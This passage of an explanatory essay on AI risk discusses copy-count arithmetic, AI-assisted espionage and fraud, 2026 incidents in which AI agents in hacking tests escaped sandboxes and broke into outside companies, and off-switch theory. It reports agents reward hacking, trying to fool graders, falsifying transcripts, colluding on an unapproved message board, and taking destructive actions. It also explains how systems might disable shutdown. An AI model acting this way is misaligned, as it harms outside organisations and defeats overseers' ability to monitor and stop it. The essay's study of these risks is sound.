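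The least certain number is the 10 tokens a second. That is faster than people talk, but agents also use tokens on reasoning, failed attempts and rereading their own notes. If a job takes ten times as many tokens, the total falls to 125,000 worker-years. Computers also tend to be less efficient at generating text than at training models. The calculation assumes that the model can do the job.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did a similar calculation and got several hundred million copies, each running for a year. He assumed that AI able to do any remote worker's job would arrive around 2036. The table compares his figures with those for a model trained on 30 trillion tokens. That model's parameter count, one trillion, is an invented round number and affects only the first two rows.

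| | Karnofsky's 2036 model | Trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Operations to train it | 10³⁰ | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Operations per second to run one copy | 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10¹³ |
| Years of non-stop running | 317 million | 285,000 |
| Worker-years of 2,000 hours | 1.4 billion | 1.25 million |

Karnofsky's copies need five times as much computing power to run, but he assumed more than 5,000 times as much for training, which accounts for the difference. He drew on a forecast by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, choosing a running requirement about a tenth of her central estimate and a training run about ten times larger than she expected anyone to manage in 2036. Both choices increase the number of copies. He argued that under her central estimates such AI would only arrive later, and with even more copies.

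His argument doesn't require superintelligence. The copies could earn money, rent more servers and fit more copies onto each one, until their numbers rivalled humanity's. He compared them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He set aside why AI systems would want to do this and considered only whether they could.

A workforce of 1.25 million is closer in size to a very large company than to humanity. It is much harder to imagine that workforce defeating the rest of the world, but it would be enormous for fraud or burglary. The figure may soon be out of date. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects the computing clusters of about 2027 to be able to run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He adds that the response time of the physical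 world or of other software may limit them.

### An espionage campaign with few spies

In September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. The hackers had built a framework that divided each attack into small technical jobs and passed them to copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the hackers told the model that they worked for security firms running defensive tests.

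Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into "a handful". If that means five, their success rate was about one in six.

In one sequence, the model spent one to four hours finding a weakness and writing an attack, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step. At that ratio, one person could supervise about 25 attacks at once. The model also kept notes on the passwords and services it had found, so that another operator could take over. But some of the passwords it reported didn't work, and some of its discoveries were public information, so people had to check everything.

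Outsiders disputed how much of this was new. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads the Anthropic team that investigated, says that building the framework was the hardest part and that people did it. He estimates that the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. That fits the upper end of Anthropic's range, because

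output per person = 1 / share of the work that people still do

If people do 10% of the work, each can produce ten times as much as before. The gain is fivefold if they do 20% and twofold if they do half. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that the computer scientist Katerina Mitrokotsa finds the 90% figure hard to accept and thinks existing scripts could have achieved similar efficiencies.

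Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, wrote in CyberScoop that nobody outside knew which tasks AI had accelerated and which the hackers could have done with standard tools. Klein's estimate doesn't settle this, because he doesn't say what tools his imaginary team of ten would have had. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published nothing that others could check. Klein replied that the company had shared technical evidence privately.

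The hackers used only some of the advantages that copies offer. They mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off, so they made little use of Claude's ability to work all night.

Later cases are stronger evidence of a gain. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, and that anyone could download frameworks that did much of what the 2025 hackers had built for themselves. One suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, used AI agents for nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens covering over 40 companies in about 34 hours. Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable, so they don't show what an ordinary criminal can do. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it had banned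 for cyber misuse, Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out for their skill at orchestrating AI rather than their technical skill.

### Fraud by the million messages

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which compiles people's complaints about internet crime, has the best public count of AI-assisted fraud. For 2025 it recorded 22,364 complaints related to AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.877 billion lost to all internet crime.

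The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. But investment fraud, where people often lose large sums, made up 71% of AI-related losses, compared with 41% of all losses. The difference in averages may reflect the kind of fraud more than the use of AI.

SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million a minimum. Victims of a cloned voice or an AI-written letter may never learn that AI was involved. But some victims would have lost their money to a human fraudster anyway, so the figure could be either too low or too high as a measure of marginal harm.

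Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated that scam operations linked to AI tools took in $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for others, as Investment Executive reported. It identified the AI users by following payments from known scammers to sellers of AI tools. Large, well-organised gangs are more likely to buy such tools, so AI probably did not cause the whole difference.

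On the fake dating apps that Anthropic shut down, more than 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages in conversations with at least 25,000 people during two weeks of April 2026. A person who typed one message a minute, eight hours a day, would send 4,800 in ten working days, so the operators would have needed about 490 such people to send as many messages by hand.

They still hired some people. The apps showed roughly one real person for every three AI personas, and the real people made video calls and followed users on social media to convince them that the service was genuine. AI also suggested replies that these workers could send with a tap. In this case, AI mostly made an old kind of fraud cheaper to run on a large scale, which adds harm if labour costs would otherwise have kept the operation small.

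### Shared errors and limited computers

A thousand copies of one model may all try the same few ways of breaking into a target, while a thousand people would try many more. Suppose a model always fails against half of all targets because it overlooks something about them, and succeeds on 20% of its attempts against the other half. A single attempt on a random target then has a 10% chance of success. A thousand attempts on that target have only about a 50% chance of at least one success, because more copies don't help if the target is one the model can't handle. A thousand people who each had an independent 10% chance would almost certainly succeed at least once.

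Operators can reduce the problem by varying the instructions or using several models. The problem is smaller when a computer can check the result. A password either works or doesn't, so a million wrong guesses matter little if one guess is right. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with easily checked results and what it can do on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers produced by leading agents. Copies are therefore likely to add more to password theft than to war planning, because nobody can test a thousand war plans and keep the one that works.

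Karnofsky's arithmetic leaves out the work of organising a large workforce. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that even human-level AI does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, a million worker-years may achieve much less than a million times what one worker achieves in a year.

Copies also run on chips that somebody owns. Whoever controls the training computers has the 1.25 million worker-years of labor, while a fraudster has to buy tokens from a provider or find his own machines. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, a worker-year would cost him $720, so the provider's consent is a bigger obstacle than the money. Anthropic, for example, banned the accounts behind the espionage campaign as it identified them over ten days.

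But the provider may not know who is using its system. One ShinyHunters operator stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

### Copies on the other side

Defenders can run copies too, and Anthropic's investigators used Claude to analyse the data from the espionage campaign. Lee similarly expected people facing a rogue AI to have the second-best system on their side. If both sides gain equally, cheap labour need not increase total harm.

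Attackers and defenders may not gain equally, though. The 2025 hackers got into perhaps five of 30 targets. If AI let them attack 300, defenders would have to cut the success rate from one in six to one in 60 to keep the number of break-ins at five. They would have to do this at organisations that may not know they are targets.

Attackers can also automate their response to new defences. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malicious software. If a product did, the agents rewrote the software and tried again until it went undetected. Attackers used to lose time whenever defenders wrote a new detection, and Anthropic thinks that AI has, at least in theory, shifted the burden back onto defenders.

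Some defences work no matter how many AI copies an attacker has. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, suggests that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by three, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together these would cut spread by a factor of 18, so a disease that each patient would otherwise pass to 15 others would reach fewer than one, and the outbreak would die out. This would apply equally to a natural pathogen and one designed by a million copies. These figures are rough guesses about measures that people have yet to put in place, and the air filters would need funding.

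Karnofsky doubts that a balance of power would help if the AI systems themselves were the threat. He thinks the combined strength of all AI systems relative to that of people would then matter, because the systems meant to defend people might join the other side. He considers this reasonably likely if developers build them all by similar methods. One objection is that even small differences between their goals could set them against each other and give people time to act. But copies of a single model would have much more in common than models from rival companies, so this kind of balance would protect people least if everyone relied on one model.

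The balance is more dependable against ordinary criminals, because nothing would lead a bank's fraud detector to help a fraudster, even if both use the same model.

### Steps that copies cannot hurry

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor place more weight on institutions than on rival AI systems. They argue that people take decades to adopt new methods where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a program from the hospital software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. More copies would only have repeated the error, which was discovered through use on real patients.

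By November 2026 they and Bommasani expected AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still held that people and organisations would set the pace of change. They call the opposing view, that superintelligence will overcome such obstacles, technological determinism. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. If a drug needed two years of discovery and eight of trials, making discovery a hundred times faster would shorten the total from ten years to just over eight.

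Kapoor and colleagues don't treat these delays as permanent. They ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. Such changes would bring useful drugs to patients sooner, but they would also shorten the delays that the argument relies on. People would still decide how far to shorten them.

The argument gives the most reason to expect little harm where an AI system needs somebody's approval. An AI system trying to build an army would still face the factory permits and curious officials that Lee describes. A data thief needs no such approval. In one of the ShinyHunters attacks, the criminals went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

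Defenders can't skip these steps as easily as attackers can. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence. But the same institutions have to build it. A hospital that takes years to adopt a diagnostic tool may take just as long to replace its vulnerable computers, and attackers can exploit them in the meantime.

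## When systems act outside what their operators allowed

In the espionage and fraud cases, people chose the victims and used AI against them. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into the computers of other organisations that nobody had chosen as targets. All the break-ins happened during tests of the models' hacking skills. They are directly relevant to the fourth premise of the argument from dependence, that a system acts only through people and through channels that people allow.

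### Instructions and access

An operator can allow something by giving an instruction, such as telling an agent to read a company's invoices, or by giving access, such as a password for the accounts system. If the password also works for approving payments, the agent can pay people nobody told it to pay.

A limit on access should protect people even if the system ignores its instructions, so the argument from dependence is stronger when it rests on such limits than on instructions. Narayanan and Kapoor follow the same reasoning when they advise giving each system only the access its task requires. But a limit on access fails if someone sets it up wrongly, or if the system is good enough at hacking to get past it. Anthropic's models used internet connections that people had left open by mistake, and OpenAI's models broke through a barrier.

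### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, a model must attack a program through a specific flaw and retrieve secret text, called the flag, as proof. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that block such work for customers. The agents worked on isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

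About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month.

In May, during training, agents had begun leaving notes for one another on an internal service that supplied them with software, and some agents reached the internet. One OpenAI team noticed this in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to agents taking the ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the notes, and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the crash did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

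By July 8 agents had set up a new message board and got past the controls on internet access again. They searched Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, for material about the test. On July 10 an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the public internet, and posted them for the other agents. The next day agents were running their own code on the company's servers. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access on several clusters of machines.

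The agents ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took production credentials and a limited amount of internal data. They also used a program belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, as a base for the attack. OpenAI says none of this affected its own customers' data.

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions in the attack failed. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, noticed that the agents issued every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result.

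Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI did. It locked the remaining agents out on July 13 and announced the attack on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI had removed its filters for the test that led to the attack. Hugging Face's team had first tried to use Anthropic's models in its defence, but the models' safety restrictions blocked much of the work, so it switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

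Meanwhile, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. On July 19 another alarm went off, and this time OpenAI stopped the test. The next day it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind and contacted Hugging Face. It announced its involvement on July 21. On July 23, two members of Congress cited the incident when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. By that day OpenAI had shut down the known work on that family of models and locked away the weights, but it found one more version running on July 29.

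### Why the agents did it

OpenAI gives cheating, or reward hacking, as a main cause. This means scoring well on a task without doing what its designers intended, and training can encourage it by accident. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI also reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways more often as training went on.

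Another cause was persistence. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Agents that spent more effort on reasoning were also more likely to join the board. OpenAI had let some of them use far more reasoning effort than its products allow, to see what they could do at their best.

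OpenAI also blames unapproved communication. It had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it thinks the habit carried over to settings without it. Agents on the board shared discoveries, divided up the work and adopted one another's goals. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because doing so would be unauthorised. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and ran the code.

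METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, sent three people to carry out a separate investigation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote while working. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands, sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

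Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check their transcripts to see whether they had used the intended flaw. They spent days trying to fool this grader, although OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

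Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked. OpenAI puts more emphasis on looking up solutions, though it agrees that most of the agents already had the right flag. The motive matters for safety because hiding the answers better would not stop a model that is trying to make its cheating look legitimate. The agents also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts, some commands or results were not what they appeared to be. All the examples the investigators found were small experiments, and the agents' written reasoning discussed deceiving the automated grader but not people. However, people investigating an incident rely on the same transcripts, so falsified ones could mislead them too.

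Transcripts published in August count against Forlini's suggestion in July that the models might not have considered their work cheating. One agent described attacking Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" before returning to its goal, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents generally recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% took part. These agents were not typical, since many had come to the board while looking for a way to cheat. Some agents refused on ethical grounds, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

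The investigation had serious limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model themselves. There was far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although Sol agents had taken part in the attack. They say they cannot rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from their report, but they say they point out any removals that were important to their conclusions.

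### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30 and, after a wider search through about 481 million transcripts, a fourth on September 9.

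All four incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, a security contractor. Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a flag. The prompt described the test as a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. The prompt also did not specify where Claude could look for the flag.

| Model | What it did | When the target looked real |
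|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this closely |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, copied data and deleted records | Recognised that it was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | Wrote that it was in a simulation and continued |
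| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company | Eventually concluded that it was real and stopped |

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because it thought the models had mistaken real companies for part of the exercise. By September it had changed its mind, and it now describes two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, which means reading evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on. The other is recklessness, which means being willing to risk harm to finish a task.

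The Mythos 5 case is the clearest example. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real, but it then decided that the internet was fake, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. It needed an account to publish the package and an email address to get the account, and it even looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Anthropic thinks a human tester would probably have realised by then that this was no longer an exercise.

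To test whether Mythos 5 had simply been confused, Anthropic reran it from various points in the transcript, altering the evidence that the internet was real. Stronger evidence made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic also showed other copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of output from the incident without the earlier conversation. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but discounted it during the task.

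The internal research model stopped in the original run but carried on attacking in most of the reruns, so the original result is less reassuring than it first looked. Opus 4.7 responded better to clues that it lacked permission, and attacked much less often when Anthropic added them.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models always wrote first that they were in a simulation, which was true this time, so the experiment is a poor guide to what they would do to real targets.

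The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 43 attacks. The rate could be higher in runs where Claude had a working connection and a good reason to use it, and lower in ordinary work, where nobody asks it to hack anything.

### Meta, Google and a shared contractor

On August 5, Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company during testing. A Meta spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular (Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini models had broken into three companies in May, also during a test by Irregular. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that the models apparently took no information. Google learned of the break-ins at the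 end of July but did not think it had to disclose them publicly (The Irish Times, 2026, *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*). Irregular told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it had fixed the problems and was developing new standards for safe testing.

Anthropic, Meta and Google used the same contractor, so their cases are weak evidence that open connections are common across the industry. They are better evidence of how the models behave, because the three companies trained their models separately and all of the models attacked real targets when a connection was available.

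Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts a different kind of case, which the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on August 4. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model used that access to take a series of unauthorised actions.

### Two ways to read the incidents

One reading is that AI systems have now attacked outsiders on their own. No person told the agents to break into Hugging Face, which had not given anyone permission to test its systems. Almost all harm of this kind is additional, because the attacks would not have happened without the models. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" about losing control of AI.

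The other reading is that people made mistakes with dangerous equipment. The companies asked the models to hack, removed safeguards that customers' versions have, and in most cases failed to cut off internet access. Ross McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, argues that the Hugging Face attack was more about containment than about the attacker. His employer, Sophos, sells security products, but the companies' own tests partly support him. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT can make its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during the ExploitGym test. Anthropic says the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents.

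Such safeguards would probably have prevented most of the damage, but they have limits. If a hundredfold reduction applied evenly to the 700 attackers at OpenAI, about seven would remain, and it took only one to find the credentials that the others used. With so few agents, though, the message board might never have grown. One kind of monitor that Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the internet as simulated. People who run open models can also leave the safeguards off, and OpenAI expects such models to reach similar abilities soon.

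The second reading is also right that the models depended on people's hardware. The agents ran commands on other organisations' machines, but the models ran on company servers throughout. OpenAI could stop them once it understood what was happening, although finding out took the companies much longer than stopping them.

| Incident | Break-in | When the developer learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 |
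| Gemini at three companies | May | End of July |
| First of Anthropic's July disclosures | April | July 24 |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August |

In Anthropic's cases, the runs had finished before anyone noticed, so nobody could stop them. Even at Hugging Face, people may have been only partly responsible for ending the attack. Many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on July 12, a day before the company locked the rest out. Wijk and colleagues suspect an outside process killed them, but do not know what it was.

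OpenAI has since said that its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which it was not using on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Staff could have prevented the break-in if they had acted on that alert. But in June they had received an alert about the same kind of behaviour and let the test continue.

The incidents show that the fourth premise does not always hold. A system can act through channels that nobody meant to allow, and a capable one can open channels that its operator has closed. The incidents do not refute the premise that people can withdraw the hardware, but doing so protects outsiders only once someone notices what the system is doing. The harm so far has been local, consisting of stolen data, deleted records and exposed passwords.

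The incidents do not show that any model had a lasting aim to escape. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, and says that none of the models in its first three cases copied itself out or deliberately tried to leave the test. OpenAI's agents did try to get out, but they did so to pass the test. When Hugging Face revoked their credentials, some noted that access had stopped working and decided to wait. The incidents also provide little evidence about motives for avoiding shutdown, since some agents ended their own runs early to gather information for the others. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether these models would do something worse in other circumstances.

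The agents' effects could still outlast them. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found secret keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping the earlier agents would not have prevented this. OpenAI also had to find what those agents had left and rebuild the machines they had compromised.

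## Why an off switch might go unused

A working off switch limits harm only if the system does not stop people from using it and people are willing to use it. Both conditions held when OpenAI stopped its hacking test in July 2026. They may not hold for a system that can plan around a shutdown, or for one that its owners and customers cannot easily do without.

### Why almost any goal is a reason to keep running

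In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines in check by "turning off the power at strategic moments". The researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a machine might resist this even if nobody had programmed it to protect itself, though others have argued that it never would. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee fails if someone switches it off on the way. If it plans well enough, it will therefore treat a shutdown as an obstacle, like a locked door, even without any fear of death.

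Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will switch a robot off before it finishes its task, and nothing else can go wrong. Disabling the switch raises the robot's chance of success from 90% to 100%. For the same reason, staying switched on is useful for nearly any task.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds gaps in this argument. A system may have several goals at once, including respect for what people want, and obeying a request to stop may serve those goals better than finishing the task. A catastrophe would also hinder many goals. For example, a robot could not fetch coffee if nobody were left to grow it. Thorstad is writing about extinction and similar disasters, and his second point is much weaker for smaller harms, because a theft or a break-in seldom interferes with the thief's other goals.

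Thorstad also examines a mathematical argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about situations that a system never encountered in training. Many sets of rewards fit the same training equally well. For any set that favours shutdown in the new situation, Krakovna and Kramar construct another for each state the system can keep returning to, by swapping that state's reward with the reward for being off. A sufficiently patient system with any of these new sets would favour staying on. If there are nine such states, and the system is equally likely to have learned any of the sets, the chance that it favours shutdown is at most one in ten.

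Thorstad rejects the assumption that all the sets are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal won't steal an unattended albino snake, even if he has never seen one, and Thorstad thinks today's models apply lessons to new situations in a similar way. He is probably right, but models can also carry over bad habits.

In tests, some models have evaded a shutdown in order to finish a task, though clear instructions to allow it usually stopped them.

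### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues looked for conditions under which a system would have a reason not to disable its off switch. The system in their model tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is, so the person's decision to switch it off is useful information.

The system moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the person. This is worth U to the person, but the system does not know U.
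- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce its plan and wait. The person, who does know U, then allows the action or switches the system off.

A person who never makes mistakes allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones:

value of waiting = E[max(U, 0)]

For example, suppose U is +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1.

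act = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7

switch off = 0

wait = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Waiting scores 2 points higher than acting because the person prevents an expected loss of 2 points. The system needs no separate rule requiring obedience. It waits because it shares the person's aim and the person knows something it doesn't.

But people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where a big red off switch would be irresponsible. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out what waiting is worth if the person sometimes chooses wrongly. If the person errs with probability e, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e:

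wait = 0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.1 × e × (−20) = 9 − 11e

Acting is still worth 7, so ignoring the switch is the better choice when 9 − 11e falls below 7, that is, when e exceeds 2/11 (about 18%).

Most of that penalty comes from false alarms. If the person never stops any action, waiting is worth 7, the same as acting, so the system has no reason to bypass the switch. If the person stops every bad action but also more than about 22% of the good ones, the system does better by bypassing the switch. So in this example, an overcautious supervisor gives the system more reason to disable the switch than one who never uses it.

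The benefit of waiting also shrinks as the system becomes more certain. In the table, the two values of U stay the same, and only the probability the system assigns to the good one changes.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting, no mistakes | Gain from waiting | Error rate above which acting pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 6 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
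| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.02 | 0.2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

A system that is certain its action is good gains nothing by waiting for a person to decide whether to switch it off, even if that person never errs. If the person might err at all, waiting is worse than acting for such a system. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should keep a system suitably uncertain about its goal, but they acknowledge that a system with too little confidence achieves little.

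### When a system stops deferring

The game assumes that the system correctly estimates its own uncertainty and the person's reliability. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes an objection by the researcher Ryan Carey, who showed that a system with wrong beliefs about the person can keep resisting correction. If the person in the example actually errs 5% of the time, waiting is worth 8.45, clearly more than acting. But a system that estimates the error rate at 30% values waiting at 5.7 and acts without asking.

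Thorstad makes a point in the game's favour, which is that an actual request to stop should change the system's beliefs. He compares this to his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting off the ground but drops it when told to. In the example, the system starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that its action is bad. If a person with a 5% error rate says stop, Bayes' rule raises that chance to

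(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 68%

The expected value of acting drops from 7 to about −10, so the system stops. But if it believes the person errs 30% of the time, the chance rises only to about 21%, acting is still worth about 4, and the system carries on. Whether the system obeys a request to stop therefore depends on how reliable it thinks the person is.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that if the system can learn about U without the person, it might disable the switch, gather information elsewhere and only then decide. For instance, if someone's old messages revealed whether the action was good, the system could read them and act only in the good cases. That is worth 9, more than waiting for anyone who makes mistakes. The same thing can happen gradually, as the system observes people for years and moves down the table towards certainty. Researchers call this the problem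 of fully updated deference. The system can still be uncertain when it stops deferring, since it stops once it would learn nothing new from a person's decision.

Even a system that shares the person's aims may not accept shutdown. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to cases where the system and the person know different things. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises its finding as showing that private information can lead even a system with the right goals to resist shutdown. For example, a system that had read thousands of pages the person had not seen could reasonably expect the person to misjudge its plan.

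The most basic objection to the off-switch game is that it assumes a system that already tries to serve the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls building such a system a difficult open problem in its own right. A system with some other goal has no reason to wait just because it is unsure what the person wants. The game is therefore better evidence about what developers should aim for than about how existing models will behave.

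Developers could also try to make a system indifferent to how long it runs. Thorstad describes agents trained this way in small grid-based games, where they collect coins and can press a button to get extra time. An ordinary agent learns to press the button because more time means more coins. An agent trained to be neutral presses it about half the time, so it collects fewer coins on average, and the loss grows with the number of coins the extra time would have brought. Thorstad calls such losses a safety tax and doubts that they are worth accepting until there is better evidence that systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe.

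The performance lost to human oversight matters because customers pay for competence. If an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day and each approval takes a supervisor a minute, the approvals would take nearly 17 hours a day, so the operator has a reason to let the agent ask less often.

*The Veto Variable* also sets out a more hopeful idea from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. If developers reward deference during training and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown, accepting shutdown may become a stable habit. The system would then not have to decide each time whether the person was reliable enough to obey.

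### A system that aims at its own shutdown

Conitzer discusses a stranger solution in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, a paper from the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). Developers would make being shut down the system's main goal. Its second goal would be to do useful work for as long as it could not get itself shut down.

The system would run inside two nested sandboxes, or sealed-off software environments. Developers would make the outer one as strong as they could, but deliberately make the inner one weak enough for a system with nearly dangerous abilities to escape. They would place a shutdown button just outside the inner sandbox. They might also set up a website that triggers a shutdown when anyone visits it. A system that could browse the internet freely, or trick a person into visiting a page, would use that ability to switch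 itself off. A weaker system would fail to escape and would continue its work.

Conitzer points out that a badly specified version could be disastrous. The system might destroy a great deal to make sure it stayed off, or build other AI systems to check that it had. He gives an informal proof that the scheme would work, but it rests on four strong assumptions:

1. Developers must anticipate every dangerous ability and provide an easier way out for each.
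2. Abilities must grow gradually enough for developers to test a system that can reach the button before they build one that is dangerous.
3. That system must actually press the button as soon as it can.
4. People must then stop building stronger systems.

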